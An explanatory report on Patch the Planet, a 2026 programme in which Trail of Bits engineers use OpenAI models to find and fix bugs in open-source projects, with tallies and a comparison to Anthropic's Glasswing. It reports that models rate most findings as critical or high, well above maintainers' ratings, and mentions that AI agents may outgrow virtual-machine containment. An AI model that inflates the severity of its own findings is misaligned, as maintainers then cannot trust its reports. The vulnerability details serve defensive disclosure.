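# Trail of Bits field reports from Patch the Planet: projects, bugs, fixes and maintainers' responses

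## What Patch the Planet is and how the reports came about

Patch the Planet is a programme in which security engineers use OpenAI's AI models to look for bugs in widely used open-source software, check the results by hand and help to fix them. Anyone may read, use and change the code of open-source software, and a great deal of other software depends on it. OpenAI and Trail of Bits, a research-focused security firm, launched the programme on 22 June 2026 with HackerOne and Calif as partners. Its early participants included cURL, a tool for transferring data over networks, and the Go and Python programming languages. Trail of Bits has since described parts of the work in blog posts that it calls field reports.

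The partners started Patch the Planet because AI tools were producing more bug reports than open-source projects could check. Each project has maintainers, who decide what goes into its code, and often there are very few of them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the announcement of the company's wider security programme, cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94 percent of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90 percent of the code added in a year. A language model can now produce a plausible report of a vulnerability (a bug that an attacker can exploit) in minutes, but somebody on that small team still has to find out whether it is true. Sherrets and Singh write in *Patch the Planet*, HackerOne's statement on the launch, that filing a report now takes less effort than confirming one.

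Trail of Bits had a further motive. In *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), it predicted that highly capable models would soon flood maintainers with reports, and said it planned to find the security bugs before that happened.

A programme for finding bugs could add to the reports maintainers already have to handle. OpenAI addressed this worry in *Patch the Planet* (2026), saying that engineers would review findings before maintainers saw them and then stay to develop patches and tests. Whether the programme helps maintainers depends largely on how well the engineers do both.

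### Who does what

OpenAI pays for the work and supplies the models. The engineers run them through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code with little supervision. The model behind the June and July reports was GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 that refuses fewer security requests and that OpenAI releases only to defenders it has vetted. On CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities, OpenAI measured 85.6 percent for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 81.8 percent for GPT-5.5. On ExploitGym, where the agent must turn a known vulnerability into a working attack, the two models scored 39.5 and 25.95 percent. Participants have since moved to later models, and Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol for a discovery that OpenAI described in October.

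Trail of Bits supplies the engineers who talk to maintainers, check findings and write fixes. HackerOne, which runs reward programs for people who report vulnerabilities, provides a platform where researchers and maintainers can manage reports and track fixes. Calif, a security firm, does additional bug hunting.

### One engagement, step by step

An engagement begins with the engineer asking the maintainer what earlier security reviews covered, which parts of the code are most worrying, and what kind of help the maintainer wants, such as new patches or better testing. The maintainer also decides how the engineer should report problems.

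At this stage the engineer needs, among other things, a threat model, which states who might attack the program, what they control and what counts as a vulnerability. For example, the threat model for a library that decompresses files might assume that an attacker can supply any file but does not control the program that calls the library. Under that model, a crash that a hostile file can trigger is a vulnerability, while a crash that can happen only when a programmer calls the library incorrectly is an ordinary bug.

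Engineers then search for bugs, often using /goal, a Codex feature that gives the agent an objective and lets it work until it meets a success condition. The agent may simply read the code, but the programme also often uses several older techniques, and the agent does the laborious parts of them.

One way to find bugs is fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to make it fail. To fuzz a decompression library, for example, you would give it many damaged files and record each one that crashes it. A library cannot run by itself, so somebody first has to write a harness, a small program that passes each generated file to the decompression function. Writing good harnesses used to take a specialist's time. In its July report on zlib, a compression library, Trail of Bits described GPT-5.5-Cyber building a set of them.

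Variant analysis starts instead from a known bug and looks for others with the same cause. The CVE list, the public catalogue of numbered vulnerabilities, is a convenient source of known bugs. For example, CVE-2026-8390 is a Firefox vulnerability involving WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code in a browser. OpenAI found it with GPT-5.5 during safety evaluations, outside Patch the Planet, and Mozilla patched it.

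In differential testing, the engineers give the same input to several programs that implement the same standard and examine where the results differ. For example, if one cryptographic library accepts a website's certificate and another rejects it, one of them may have a bug.

All of these methods yield candidates, many of which are wrong. OpenAI states that Trail of Bits engineers manually reviewed every security issue before submitting it to a maintainer. The engineer reproduces the evidence, compares the finding with the project's documentation and threat model, and reassesses its severity. The main purpose is to catch false positives, which are reported bugs that are not real or that have no security effect under the project's threat model. For example, the agent might report that the decompression library crashes when the calling program passes it a negative length. Even if the crash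 is real, the security report is a false positive because no attacker can cause the crash under the threat model above.

Severity needs a human check for much the same reason. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that models rate everything as critical without explicit guidance. The firm found that project-specific documentation helped most. The security documentation of pyca/cryptography, a Python library for encryption, was "dramatically effective" at cutting false positives, though the post gives no figure for the reduction. The most consistent results came from projects with a file such as AGENTS.md, which holds instructions for coding agents and can direct them to the right documents. Engineers therefore also use the project's own rules to filter candidates before reviewing them by hand.

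The evidence that engineers kept to the rule comes from the partners themselves. Press coverage of the launch, such as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026), attributes the claim to OpenAI without verifying it. Maintainers can judge this better because they would notice if bad reports got through.

Engineers also remove duplicates, because several people running similar models on the same code tend to find the same bugs. Trail of Bits considers this the easiest part to automate. Even simple AI tools that compare a new report with the open ones do well, particularly when they compare the affected lines of code.

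For a confirmed bug, the engineer develops a patch in the form the maintainer prefers and helps with testing. Most open-source projects keep a public tracker, where an issue is a report of a problem, such as a program crashing when it opens an empty file. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a maintainer merges to accept it into the project. At python.org, the engineers proposed an automatic scan for security mistakes in the project's build scripts, and the project now runs it. Some of their proposed features for RustCrypto, a collection of cryptographic libraries, were still in review at the time of the launch post. Proposed and merged changes need separate counts because a change doesn't protect anyone until it is merged.

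Maintainers may also write the fix themselves. They keep the final say over which patches go in and how the project handles disclosure.

Disclosure is the last step. A harmless bug can go straight into the public tracker, but publicly reporting a dangerous one would alert attackers before users had a fix. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds the vulnerability keeps it private until the project has had time to fix it. Projects take private reports through HackerOne, GitHub advisories or closed mailing lists. Because these reports start out private, any public tally of the programme's work is incomplete.

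The largest example so far concerns PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* post of 21 October 2026 describes two months of preparation to address critical vulnerabilities in it. Calif had found a critical flaw as part of the programme. PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release, while the security companies Wiz and Cloudflare, among others, helped prepare protections ahead of the disclosure. Wiz had also discovered the vulnerabilities independently. If two groups of defenders can find the same flaws at around the same time, an attacker might too, so secrecy protects users only for a limited time.

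### What a project receives

Patch the Planet is free for maintainers. According to Trail of Bits' programme page, a project gets one engineer working full-time on its codebase for a week, providing patches as well as findings, and six months of ChatGPT Pro, a paid tier of OpenAI's chatbot. The subscription includes conditional access to Codex Security, an OpenAI tool that scans code for vulnerabilities, tries to validate them and drafts fixes. OpenAI's launch statement also lists credits for using its models in the project's own automated tools.

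Much of the help is meant to last beyond the week. Dan Guido, the chief executive of Trail of Bits, told WIRED that only about half the time so far had gone into finding bugs. The rest went into customising agents for each codebase and teaching maintainers to use them, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs*. Risky Bulletin's *Trail of Bits and OpenAI patch the planet* (2026) summarises another interview with Guido and divides the time differently, with as much spent on development processes, architecture and other foundations as on finding and fixing bugs combined. Neither article includes a record of hours, so "about half" is best read as a rough description of priorities.

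### The opening sprint

The work began with a five-day sprint across 19 projects, shortly before the public launch. The partners say the sprint uncovered hundreds of bugs and produced dozens of merged patches.

Accounts differ on how many people took part. OpenAI wrote that Trail of Bits had committed its "entire security research organization". Trail of Bits wrote that it had cleared the schedules of "dozens" of engineers. WIRED reported 25 engineers, roughly a fifth of the workforce. These accounts can all be true if the research organisation has about 25 people in a firm of about 125, though "dozens" usually suggests more than 25. WIRED's number is the only exact one. Twenty-five engineers working for five days make 125 working days, or between six and seven for each of the 19 projects, which is close to the week that the programme now offers each new participant.

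By launch day more than 30 projects had committed to take part.

### The reports and who paid for them

Trail of Bits published its launch post, *Introducing Patch the Planet*, on 22 June 2026. It surveys the first week and promises more detailed accounts. The field report on zlib followed on 2 July and covers a single fuzzing campaign. *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet*, published on 28 July, collects techniques that Trail of Bits engineers arrived at independently, with the prompts they used. A post of 26 August argues that a virtual machine, a simulated computer often used to confine AI agents, may no longer be enough to contain models this capable.

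In its later writing, Trail of Bits shifts its focus from finding bugs to fixing them. It has published data on the quality of patches written by humans and by agents, drawn partly from Patch the Planet and partly from its consulting work. With the data, it released two plug-ins for coding agents, one for developing patches and one for checking whether a patch has broken something else.

Trail of Bits wrote all of these posts about its own work. It lists the launch post and the /goal report under the firm's name, with no individual engineer as author. OpenAI funds the researchers and, Guido told WIRED, gives the firm unmetered access to its models. The launch announcements from OpenAI, Trail of Bits and HackerOne do not include the amount of funding.

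OpenAI and Trail of Bits therefore both gain from a good result. OpenAI launched the programme on the same day as an improved GPT-5.5-Cyber. WIRED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were then competing over security models and preparing to go public. Trail of Bits sells expert review, and it argues in its launch post that finding bugs has become easy and that the expensive part is now the work that follows. That may well be right, but it is also a reason to hire Trail of Bits. The company also paid for its interview with Risky Bulletin.

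Parts of the reports can still be verified, since anyone can look up a public pull request and see whether a maintainer merged it. Estimates of time saved are harder to check. Trail of Bits estimated that the zlib work would have taken one expert two to three weeks by hand, while OpenAI, citing the firm, said "at least several weeks". The published cases are also not a random sample of what the engineers found, because the firm chooses which work to write up and can describe a vulnerability in detail only after disclosure is complete.

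## Which projects took part and what the counts show

The 19 projects in the opening sprint are mostly software that other programs depend on, so a bug in one of them can affect people who have never heard of it. In its launch post, Trail of Bits named 14 of them, counting Python and python.org separately. The firm's list of public fixes adds go-jose and Let's Encrypt. By what they do, the known projects are:

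- Networking: cURL transfers data for a great many programs and devices. aiohttp and urllib3 let Python programs make web requests, freenginx is a web server, and NATS Server passes messages between the parts of a large application.
- Cryptography: pyca/cryptography and RustCrypto supply encryption to programs written in Python and Rust. go-jose signs and encrypts the tokens that web services use to identify users. Let's Encrypt issues the free certificates that let browsers confirm which website they have reached.
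- Languages: a bug in the standard library of Go or Python can reach any program that uses the affected part. People download Python itself from python.org.
- Package supply: Python developers install most of their packages from PyPI. Sigstore lets people check who published a piece of software.
- Messaging: SimpleX is a private chat application.
- Data storage: Valkey is a database that keeps data in memory so that applications can read it quickly.

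The compression library zlib probably took part in the first week too. The launch post describes a fuzzing lab for an unnamed C library, and the July field report describes what seems to be the same lab, built for zlib.

The programme had grown to 70 codebases by 29 October, according to Trail of Bits' *Issues found*, a page that lists every merged fix. A week later the count was 72. Some of the growth may come from finer counting, since SimpleX, for example, now appears as two codebases. Newer projects on the October list include the Rust compiler, the SQLite database, kubernetes-client (a Java library for controlling clusters of servers), vLLM (which runs language models) and Scapy (a Python tool for building and inspecting network packets). Keycloak, a login server, appears in the July report on /goal but had no merged fix on the October list.

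### The public list of 22 June

On launch day, Trail of Bits (2026) published a list of the pull requests and issues from the first week that were already public. Maintainers had merged 37 of the 64 pull requests, and 27 were still open. Of the 51 issues, 19 had led to a fix and 32 were open.

RustCrypto (10), aiohttp (8), Python (7), and go-jose and Let's Encrypt (5 between them) account for 30 of the 37 merges. The number of merges depends a lot on how each project handles changes, so it is a poor measure of where the engineers did their best work. Go's maintainers asked for issues and no patches, so Go has no merges and accounts for 18 of the 32 open issues. freenginx has no merged pull requests on the list either, but it had already fixed five of the bugs the engineers reported.

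"Merged" also doesn't always mean that a maintainer accepted a patch from Trail of Bits. The aiohttp maintainers wrote all eight of their fixes themselves, working from private reports, and a go-jose maintainer wrote another. That leaves at most 28 merged patches by the firm's engineers. The launch post says that the engineers "showed up with the patches" and gives the figure of 37, which credits them with about a third more than they wrote. (The same post does explain, further down, who fixed aiohttp.)

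Trail of Bits wrote that the first week uncovered "hundreds" of bugs, while OpenAI wrote of hundreds of security issues, which is a stronger claim because many bugs have no effect on security. Nobody can confirm either claim from the public list, because the number of distinct bugs on it is well short of "hundreds". The list has 115 entries, and some bugs appear twice, once as an issue and once as the pull request that fixes it. go-jose, for instance, has an issue about stripping whitespace from signed data and a separate pull request that fixes it. Other pull requests add a feature or an automatic scan and don't fix a particular bug.

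The missing ones would have to be in private reports, which is plausible because coordinated disclosure keeps dangerous bugs out of the public trackers at first. The later *Issues found* page also shows a peak of 224 reports on a single day, 2 June. That supports a claim of hundreds of reports, but not of hundreds of real bugs, because the page counts every report filed, including those closed during triage (the first check of whether a report is right and how serious it is).

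### The tally in November

By 5 November, Trail of Bits' programme page listed 2,055 issues found. Of these, 1,376 were awaiting a patch and 679 had one. Maintainers had merged 472 of the patches, and the other 207 were open.

You can turn these numbers into two quite different success rates:

- Merged fixes as a share of issues found: 472 / 2,055, or about 23 percent.
- Merged fixes as a share of patches written: 472 / 679, or about 70 percent.

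The 23 percent figure estimates the share of issues reported by the engineers that no longer threaten users who install the latest code. The 70 percent figure shows how often patches are merged once someone has written them. If the engineers reported another 1,000 bugs tomorrow and wrote no patches, the share of issues fixed would drop to about 15 percent, but the share of patches merged would stay at 70 percent.

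The merged total includes fixes that maintainers wrote, and all eight of aiohttp's June fixes are still on the October list, so 70 percent is not the rate at which maintainers accept Trail of Bits' patches. The tally lists every patch as either open or merged, so any that maintainers rejected must be somewhere else in the count or missing from it.

The 23 percent figure may understate the share of real bugs that have been fixed. The October page indicates that the total includes reports closed during triage, and "awaiting a patch" is the only stage where those could plausibly be counted. If so, some of the 1,376 reports in that stage will never get a patch because there is nothing to fix. If 300 of the reports were wrong, for instance, the share of real bugs fixed would be about 27 percent. Trail of Bits hasn't published the number of closed reports, which would be one of the most useful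 figures for judging the programme, since its main promise to maintainers is that bad reports won't reach them.

Still, patches lag behind reports. Between 29 October and 5 November, the number of reports rose by 19 and maintainers merged six more fixes, but the number of patches written stayed at 679. One week is too short to show a trend, but these figures fit the firm's argument that finding bugs has become the easy part.

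### Where the merged fixes are

Merged fixes are the easiest count to verify. The October page from Trail of Bits lists all 466 fixes merged by then, and all but 17 entries link to a pull request.

Scapy accounts for 226 of the 466 fixes, nearly half, followed by vLLM with 45 and cURL with 21. The fixes fall under only 32 project names, so more than half of the 70 codebases had no merged fix on the list. Some of those may have joined recently, and the list is incomplete. NATS Server, for example, had merged two pull requests by 22 June but isn't on it. A project's absence therefore doesn't prove that its bugs are unfixed. Still, the 472 fixes are not spread evenly over the 72 codebases.

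The list may also contain duplicates. Four of the Scapy entries concern PostgreSQL traffic that stops a packet capture. They might be separate defects in neighbouring code, or several runs of the agent might have found the same defect and reported it under different titles. One entry is rated high severity and the other three medium, which suggests that nobody reconciled them.

Even when the findings are distinct, there can be more fixes than patches. The June list has one merged pull request that tightens an old interface on python.org, and that change probably fixed all four findings about the interface in the October list. The June and November totals therefore count different things, and the rise from 37 to 472 doesn't mean that the number of merged pull requests grew nearly thirteenfold.

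The headline tally omits severity, which matters at least as much as the number of fixes. On the October list, about 70 of the 466 merged fixes are rated high, none is rated critical, and 42 are "undetermined". Around 50 of the high-rated fixes are in Scapy. The roughly 1,570 reports without a merged fix have no public ratings. Fixing 23 percent of the reports might remove most of the risk if the engineers and maintainers dealt with the most dangerous bugs first, but rather little if dangerous bugs remain among the rest.

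The tally also omits the hours engineers worked and the amount of computing the models used, so outsiders can't calculate what a merged fix cost or whether giving the same money to the maintainers would have achieved more. It may not cover the whole programme either. The merged fixes listed on 29 October don't include one for Calif's critical PHP flaw, although OpenAI credits that flaw to Patch the Planet and had described PHP's fixes and release eight days earlier.

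### Comparison with Project Glasswing

Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, has a similar effort called Project Glasswing, which it launched in April 2026. Its Claude models search for vulnerabilities in open-source software, and Anthropic tracks the results on a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded an early total of 1,596 vulnerabilities disclosed to 281 projects by 22 May. By 2 November the number of disclosed vulnerabilities on the dashboard of Anthropic (2026) had more than tripled. That date is close enough to set the dashboard's figures beside those of Patch the Planet:

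| | Patch the Planet, 5 November | Anthropic, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects or codebases | 72 | 680 |
| Reported | 2,055 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 472 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of reported | 23% | 12% |

On these numbers, the share of reports that get fixed is nearly twice as high for Patch the Planet as for Anthropic. Some advantage is unsurprising, because Patch the Planet's engineers write patches, while Anthropic counts fixes that maintainers wrote. But the comparison is rough, for several reasons.

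The two programmes count different things. Anthropic counts vulnerabilities and prioritises critical and high-severity ones. Patch the Planet's figures include many smaller problems, some of which Trail of Bits rates as informational. Small problems may be quicker to fix, but maintainers may also be less inclined to fix them, so it isn't clear how this difference affects the comparison.

The amount of checking also differs. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of Anthropic's findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94 percent. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without that review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. It warns that these reports may contain false positives. Patch the Planet's stated rule is that an engineer checks every security issue first.

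The choice of denominator can change the share fixed even more. Anthropic also publishes the number of candidates its models produced before anybody checked them, 37,966, and under 2 percent of those have fixes. Patch the Planet's public tally has no equivalent figure, so the 2 percent and 23 percent rates aren't comparable.

At least 226 of the October reports were about Scapy, which leaves at most 1,810 for the other codebases. Those codebases had 240 merged fixes, equal to at least 13 percent of their reports. That share could be much higher, depending on how many Scapy reports remain unfixed, but it could also be almost the same as Anthropic's, in which case Scapy would account for most of the apparent gap.

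An outside check of Anthropic's data gives some idea of how much such dashboards can leave out. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard with the more detailed ledger Anthropic publishes alongside it. The dashboard listed 421 findings as patched, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can repeat the comparison. Anthropic later made its own corrections, lowering three totals in November after it found that many of the reported findings were duplicates (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

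Garrity could do this because the ledger has an entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, even while the details are secret. Until Anthropic publishes a finding, its entry contains a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the finding's text. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but after publication anyone can recompute it and confirm that the text hasn't changed since the hash was posted. Trail of Bits could use the same method to let outsiders check its "hundreds" of bugs as they become public. So far its public record gives details only for merged fixes and for issues and pull requests that were public from the start.

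## What kinds of bugs were found and fixed

Most of the bugs on Trail of Bits' first-week list fall into a few kinds. Some programs sent credentials to the wrong place or left old permissions active. Others let one client use too much memory, or wrote to memory they shouldn't have. Cryptographic libraries made mistakes in unusual calculations or didn't follow a standard, and release tools handled the wrong files.

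Public detail about the bugs varies a lot. aiohttp's maintainers described each of their fixes in release notes, and two of the bugs have CVEs. For most other projects, the list has only a one-line title per finding, such as "mail proxy leaves a stale upstream connection pointer after close". A title like that identifies the defect but not who could trigger it, so for NATS Server, go-jose, freenginx, RustCrypto and Go, readers have to infer the consequences partly from how the software works.

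### Credentials and permissions

After a login, a website sends the visitor's program a cookie, a short piece of text that the program returns with each later request so that the site can recognise the visitor. Anyone who obtains this cookie can usually act as that user. A site can name a domain when it sets a cookie so that its subdomains receive the cookie too. If it names none, the cookie is "host-only", and the program should return it only to the exact host that set it.

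aiohttp followed this rule until a program saved its cookies to disk and loaded them again, at which point the host-only mark disappeared (#12824). Suppose a script logs in to example.com, saves its cookies and restarts. Before the restart, aiohttp sends the login cookie only to example.com. Afterwards it also sends the cookie to blog.example.com if the script makes a request there. If an outside company runs the blog, or an attacker has taken it over, they receive the login cookie.

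Since version 3.14.1, aiohttp has kept the host-only mark when cookies are saved and reloaded. In the same change, the maintainers made reloaded cookies keep their original expiry time; previously, their lifetime restarted on loading. Loaded cookies now also go through the same acceptance rules as new ones.

The flaw was old but hard to exploit. OSV's *GHSA-2fqr-mr3j-6wp8* (2026), from a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists every version of aiohttp before 3.14.1 as affected and gives the severity as 1.3 out of 10 (Low). An attacker would need to control a subdomain, and the victim's program would have to reload its cookies and visit that subdomain.

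The other aiohttp credential bug involved digest authentication, which lets a client prove that it knows a password without sending it (#12825). The server sends a random value, and the client hashes this value together with the password and sends back the hash. Somebody who captures the hash can't read the password from it, but can guess passwords, hash each guess the same way and look for a match.

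aiohttp could answer a challenge from the wrong website. Suppose a program holds a password for api.example.com, and that site redirects it to a server that an attacker controls. The attacker's server could send a challenge, and aiohttp would reply with a hash computed from the api.example.com password. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-54276 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the attacker would probably first need a flaw in the real site that lets outsiders choose where it redirects people. Even then, the attacker should be able to recover the credentials only if the cryptography is weak or somebody has reused a password.

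The fix ties the credentials to the origin (protocol, host and port) of the first request. aiohttp now answers a challenge from a different origin only if the first origin has listed it as sharing the same login. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-54276* gives the advisory's workaround for people who couldn't upgrade, which is to stop following redirects. OSV's *CVE-2026-54276* (2026) records a severity of 6.3 (Medium).

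Another aiohttp bug involved the reuse of open connections (#12835). When aiohttp opens an encrypted connection, it checks that the server's certificate matches a hostname, which a program can set for each request. aiohttp ignored that setting when it picked an open connection to reuse, so a request that required a certificate for one host could travel over a connection checked against another. The maintainers added the hostname to the information that aiohttp compares before reusing a connection.

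NATS Server had a similar problem with outdated permissions. In its operator mode, the server takes each client's identity and permissions from signed tokens. To change an account, an administrator issues an updated token, and the server should apply every change, including removals. The engineers found two settings that stayed in effect after an update removed them.

One bug affected external authorisation (#8272). NATS's *Auth callout* describes a setup in which a separate service looks up each client and decides whether to let it in. The server could leave this setup on after an account update that should have turned it off. An administrator might have retired the service because they no longer trusted it, and would reasonably assume that it had stopped deciding who could log in.

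The other setting was the default permissions that an account passes on to its users (#8273). If an administrator withdrew a default permission, clients that were already connected kept it. A dismissed contractor with an open connection might, for example, have gone on reading messages about orders. The maintainers merged fixes for both problems. One clears the old authorisation setting, and the other refreshes the inherited permissions.

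Boulder, the software that issues certificates for Let's Encrypt, had a bug of the same type. It could approve a change to an account based on an outdated copy of the account's details (#8795). The proposed fix, which was still open on 22 June, makes Boulder fetch the current details. In all these cases, the program stores the result of an earlier check and keeps using it after the facts have changed. Such bugs are easy to miss because each piece of code can look correct by itself.

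go-jose had trouble connecting a signature with the identity of the signer (#241). The library checks signed messages, and one message can carry several signatures, each with a header that may name the key behind it. Some applications read the header to find out who sent the message. This is safe only if the header belongs to the signature that go-jose verified, and Trail of Bits reported that it might not. Suppose a message carries one header naming Alice's key and another naming Bob's. If go-jose verifies Alice's signature and the application reads Bob's header, the application will credit Bob with a message that he never signed.

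A go-jose maintainer wrote the fix, which chooses the verification key separately for each signature. The first-week list shows the fix as merged but the issue as open, so some of the problem may have remained.

Another go-jose bug (#237) was that the library removed all whitespace from a signed message before parsing it. The messages use JSON, a text format in which spaces matter only inside quotation marks. Removing the space from a header field called "k id", which has no standard meaning, turns it into "kid", the field that identifies a key. go-jose could therefore act on a field that other software wouldn't find in the same message. The fix leaves internal whitespace alone.

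The most worrying go-jose title concerns a bug that made the library accept forged signatures if the message contained a malformed key (#249). The engineers proposed a fix that rejects such keys, but maintainers had not merged it by 22 June.

### Resource limits and memory

A server needs to limit how much memory each client can use, or a single attacker can exhaust the memory and stop the server from answering anyone else. aiohttp had such limits, but Trail of Bits found that some took effect only after the server had stored the attacker's data.

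For example, aiohttp limits the length of a line in a request (#12826). Suppose the limit is 8,000 bytes and an attacker sends a line of 20,000 bytes in four pieces of 5,000. aiohttp's C parser compared each piece with the limit separately. Each was under 8,000, so the whole line got through. The fixed parser keeps a running total, which reaches 10,000 at the second piece, and rejects the line there.

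aiohttp also has a parser written in Python, which already kept a running total in this case. The Python parser had a gap of its own, however. It checked one type of line when the line arrived in pieces and missed it when the line arrived whole. The same release closes that gap too, although Trail of Bits doesn't include the fix in its list.

Two other fixes limit how much data aiohttp accumulates:

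- A client can send several requests over one connection without waiting for replies (#12830). If the first request kept the server busy, aiohttp went on reading and storing the rest with no upper limit. It now stops reading when the queue is full and resumes as the server catches up.
- A small compressed upload can expand into a very large one (#12828). aiohttp tried to read the expanded data in portions, but taking out one portion made room for more, and aiohttp added the new data to the same portion. It now returns only what was there when the read began.

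A related bug left resources in use after a client disconnected halfway through a response (#12831). For example, a file being sent could stay open, and a server that never closes such files will eventually be unable to open more. The maintainers moved the clean-up step so that it always runs, even after an error. The eighth aiohttp fix tightens the checks on WebSocket messages, which a client and server exchange over a single connection that stays open (#12817). The release notes don't describe what the old checks missed.

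aiohttp is mostly Python code, and Python prevents a program from writing outside the memory it has reserved. freenginx, an offshoot of the widely used nginx, is a C program and has no such protection. A mistake there can overwrite unrelated data. Attackers can sometimes exploit that to take control of a server, though often they can only crash it.

Two of the five freenginx bugs with fixes were overflows, in which a program writes more data than it has reserved space for. One involved HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol (#21). HTTP/3 puts a prefix in front of each block of data to record the block's length, and the prefix itself varies in size. A length of up to 63 fits in one byte, a length of up to 16,383 needs two, and larger lengths need four or eight. A program that reserves two bytes for the prefix and then sends a block of 20,000 bytes would write past the end of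 its space. The title of the freenginx report states only that the prefix can exceed its allocation, but a miscalculation like this would explain it.

The other overflow could happen when freenginx forwarded a request using gRPC, which programs use to call each other over a network (#28). An oversized path, the part of a web address after the hostname, made the rebuilt request too big for the memory set aside for it. The path normally comes from the client, so this bug looks more dangerous than most on the list, but it would matter only on servers that forward gRPC traffic.

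The remaining three were stale pointers (#23 to #25). A pointer holds the address of data in memory. It becomes stale when the program releases that memory, which may then hold something else. If the program uses the pointer again, it reads or changes the wrong data. freenginx could leave stale pointers in its mail features and in the code that compresses web pages. The usual repair is to clear the pointer as soon as the program releases the memory.

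A stale pointer does no harm unless the program uses it again, so it's hard to judge a bug's severity from its title. For example, curl (2026), the project's own vulnerability file, describes a flaw in cURL that can lead an application to use released memory after a failed FTP directory listing. The maintainers rated it Low, perhaps because it only occurs if the application copies or reuses the connection's settings in a particular way after the failure.

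In programs written in Go, mistakes in handling malformed data more often end in an immediate crash. NATS Server could crash while restoring damaged data about scheduled messages (#8268), and go-jose could crash after decrypting a message that lacked one of its headers (#238). Both projects fixed their bugs in the first week. A crash is still a security problem if an attacker can cause it at will, but it doesn't give the attacker control of the machine.

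### Arithmetic errors in RustCrypto

Cryptographic methods such as RSA use whole numbers that are hundreds of digits long. A processor typically handles 64 binary digits at a time, so a library splits each number into pieces called limbs and works through them one by one. RustCrypto's library for this arithmetic is crypto-bigint.

One merged change repaired the library's OR operation, which compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever either number has a 1 (#1270). The operation went wrong when the number on the right had more limbs than the number on the left. To see how this could happen, imagine limbs of only four bits:

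- The left number is 3, or 0011, which fits in one limb.
- The right number is 20, or 0001 0100, which needs two.
- The correct result is 0001 0111, or 23.
- If the code keeps only as many limbs as the left number has, it computes 0011 OR 0100 and gets 0111, or 7.

A calculation that uses the result will then continue with 7, and nothing warns the programmer.

Another fix (#1283) corrected an overflow in calculating the number of limbs. A common method is to add the limb size minus one to the number of bits, then divide by the limb size and drop the remainder. With 8-bit limbs, a 250-bit number needs (250 + 7) / 8, or 32 limbs. But if the computer stored the bit count in a space that could only hold values up to 255, the sum of 257 would wrap around to 1, and 1 / 8 would give zero limbs. crypto-bigint's real limit is about 4.3 billion bits, so the error occurs only with numbers that take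 up about half a gigabyte, which few programs would ever use.

Other fixes handle easily missed cases. Arithmetic "modulo m" keeps only the remainder after division by m, so 17 modulo 5 is 2. Modulo 1, every remainder is 0, and the library now stores all these results as 0 (#1280). Another change keeps certain length checks on in the released version of a program (#1272). Rust programmers often use checks that run only during development so that the released version runs faster, but users can then hit a problem that the developers' tests would have caught.

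Trail of Bits describes this work as correctness fixes and doesn't present each one as a vulnerability, which seems right, since a properly made RSA key never has a modulus of 1. The errors could still matter when a program accepts a key from a stranger, who can choose the numbers in it. pyca/cryptography took a similar precaution when it merged stricter handling of the parameters for Diffie–Hellman, a method for two parties to agree on a secret key (#15016). Matching work on RSA keys was still open on 22 June (#15015).

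### Go and the standards for secure connections

Of the 18 reports to Go, eight concern TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and nine concern X.509, the standard format for the certificates that identify websites. The last is about ML-DSA, a newer signature method designed to resist quantum computers. The reports are a mixed group:

| Kind of problem | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Departures from a standard's rules | 7 | Go can create a certificate with the serial number zero |
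| Shared data, or mistakes by the calling program | 5 | A program can accidentally change Go's internal list of certificate names |
| Crashes, slowness or missing limits | 4 | On Apple systems, a malformed hostname can crash certificate checking |
| Errors in numbers or randomness | 2 | A large number in an identifier can overflow |

The serial number is an example of a departure that is probably harmless (#79855). The X.509 rules for the internet require a positive serial number. If a company's internal tool used Go to make a certificate with serial number zero, stricter software might refuse it. The connection would fail, but an attacker would gain nothing obvious.

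Departures like this turned up partly because of how the teams searched. OpenAI says the teams used Codex to write tests from published specifications and then looked for behaviour that differed. This method finds departures whether or not anyone could exploit them.

Go's developers already knew that their library isn't perfectly strict. A test file from Go (2026) lists certificates that the library accepts even though a shared collection of test cases marks them as invalid, with a reason for each exception. For one group of these, the developers think they should consider changing the code. One possible reason to wait is that rejecting every imperfect certificate would break some connections that work today.

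Lenient parsing becomes dangerous when two programs interpret the same data differently. For example, one program might approve a certificate after ignoring extra bytes at the end, while another reads those bytes as instructions. Go's parsers accept trailing bytes in several X.509 structures (#79860), but the report's title doesn't identify a program that would interpret them differently.

Another report (#79864) concerns a limit that Go documents but doesn't enforce, and it may need only a change to the documentation. A certificate can list many hostnames, and the authority above it can carry many rules about which names are allowed. The limit applies to the number of comparisons between names and rules, and is meant to stop abnormal certificates from consuming too many resources. With 1,000 names and 1,000 rules, the old method could need a million comparisons.

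By December 2025, Go's developers had changed the method. According to the commit message for Go's *crypto/x509*, the old method needed a cap on comparisons to stop attackers from overloading a program. The new one scales much better and might need something like 20,000 steps for the same certificate. The developers may have dropped the cap because they no longer needed it and left its description in place. If so, the report is accurate and a programmer who relies on the setting is mistaken about what it does, but an attacker can't do much with it.

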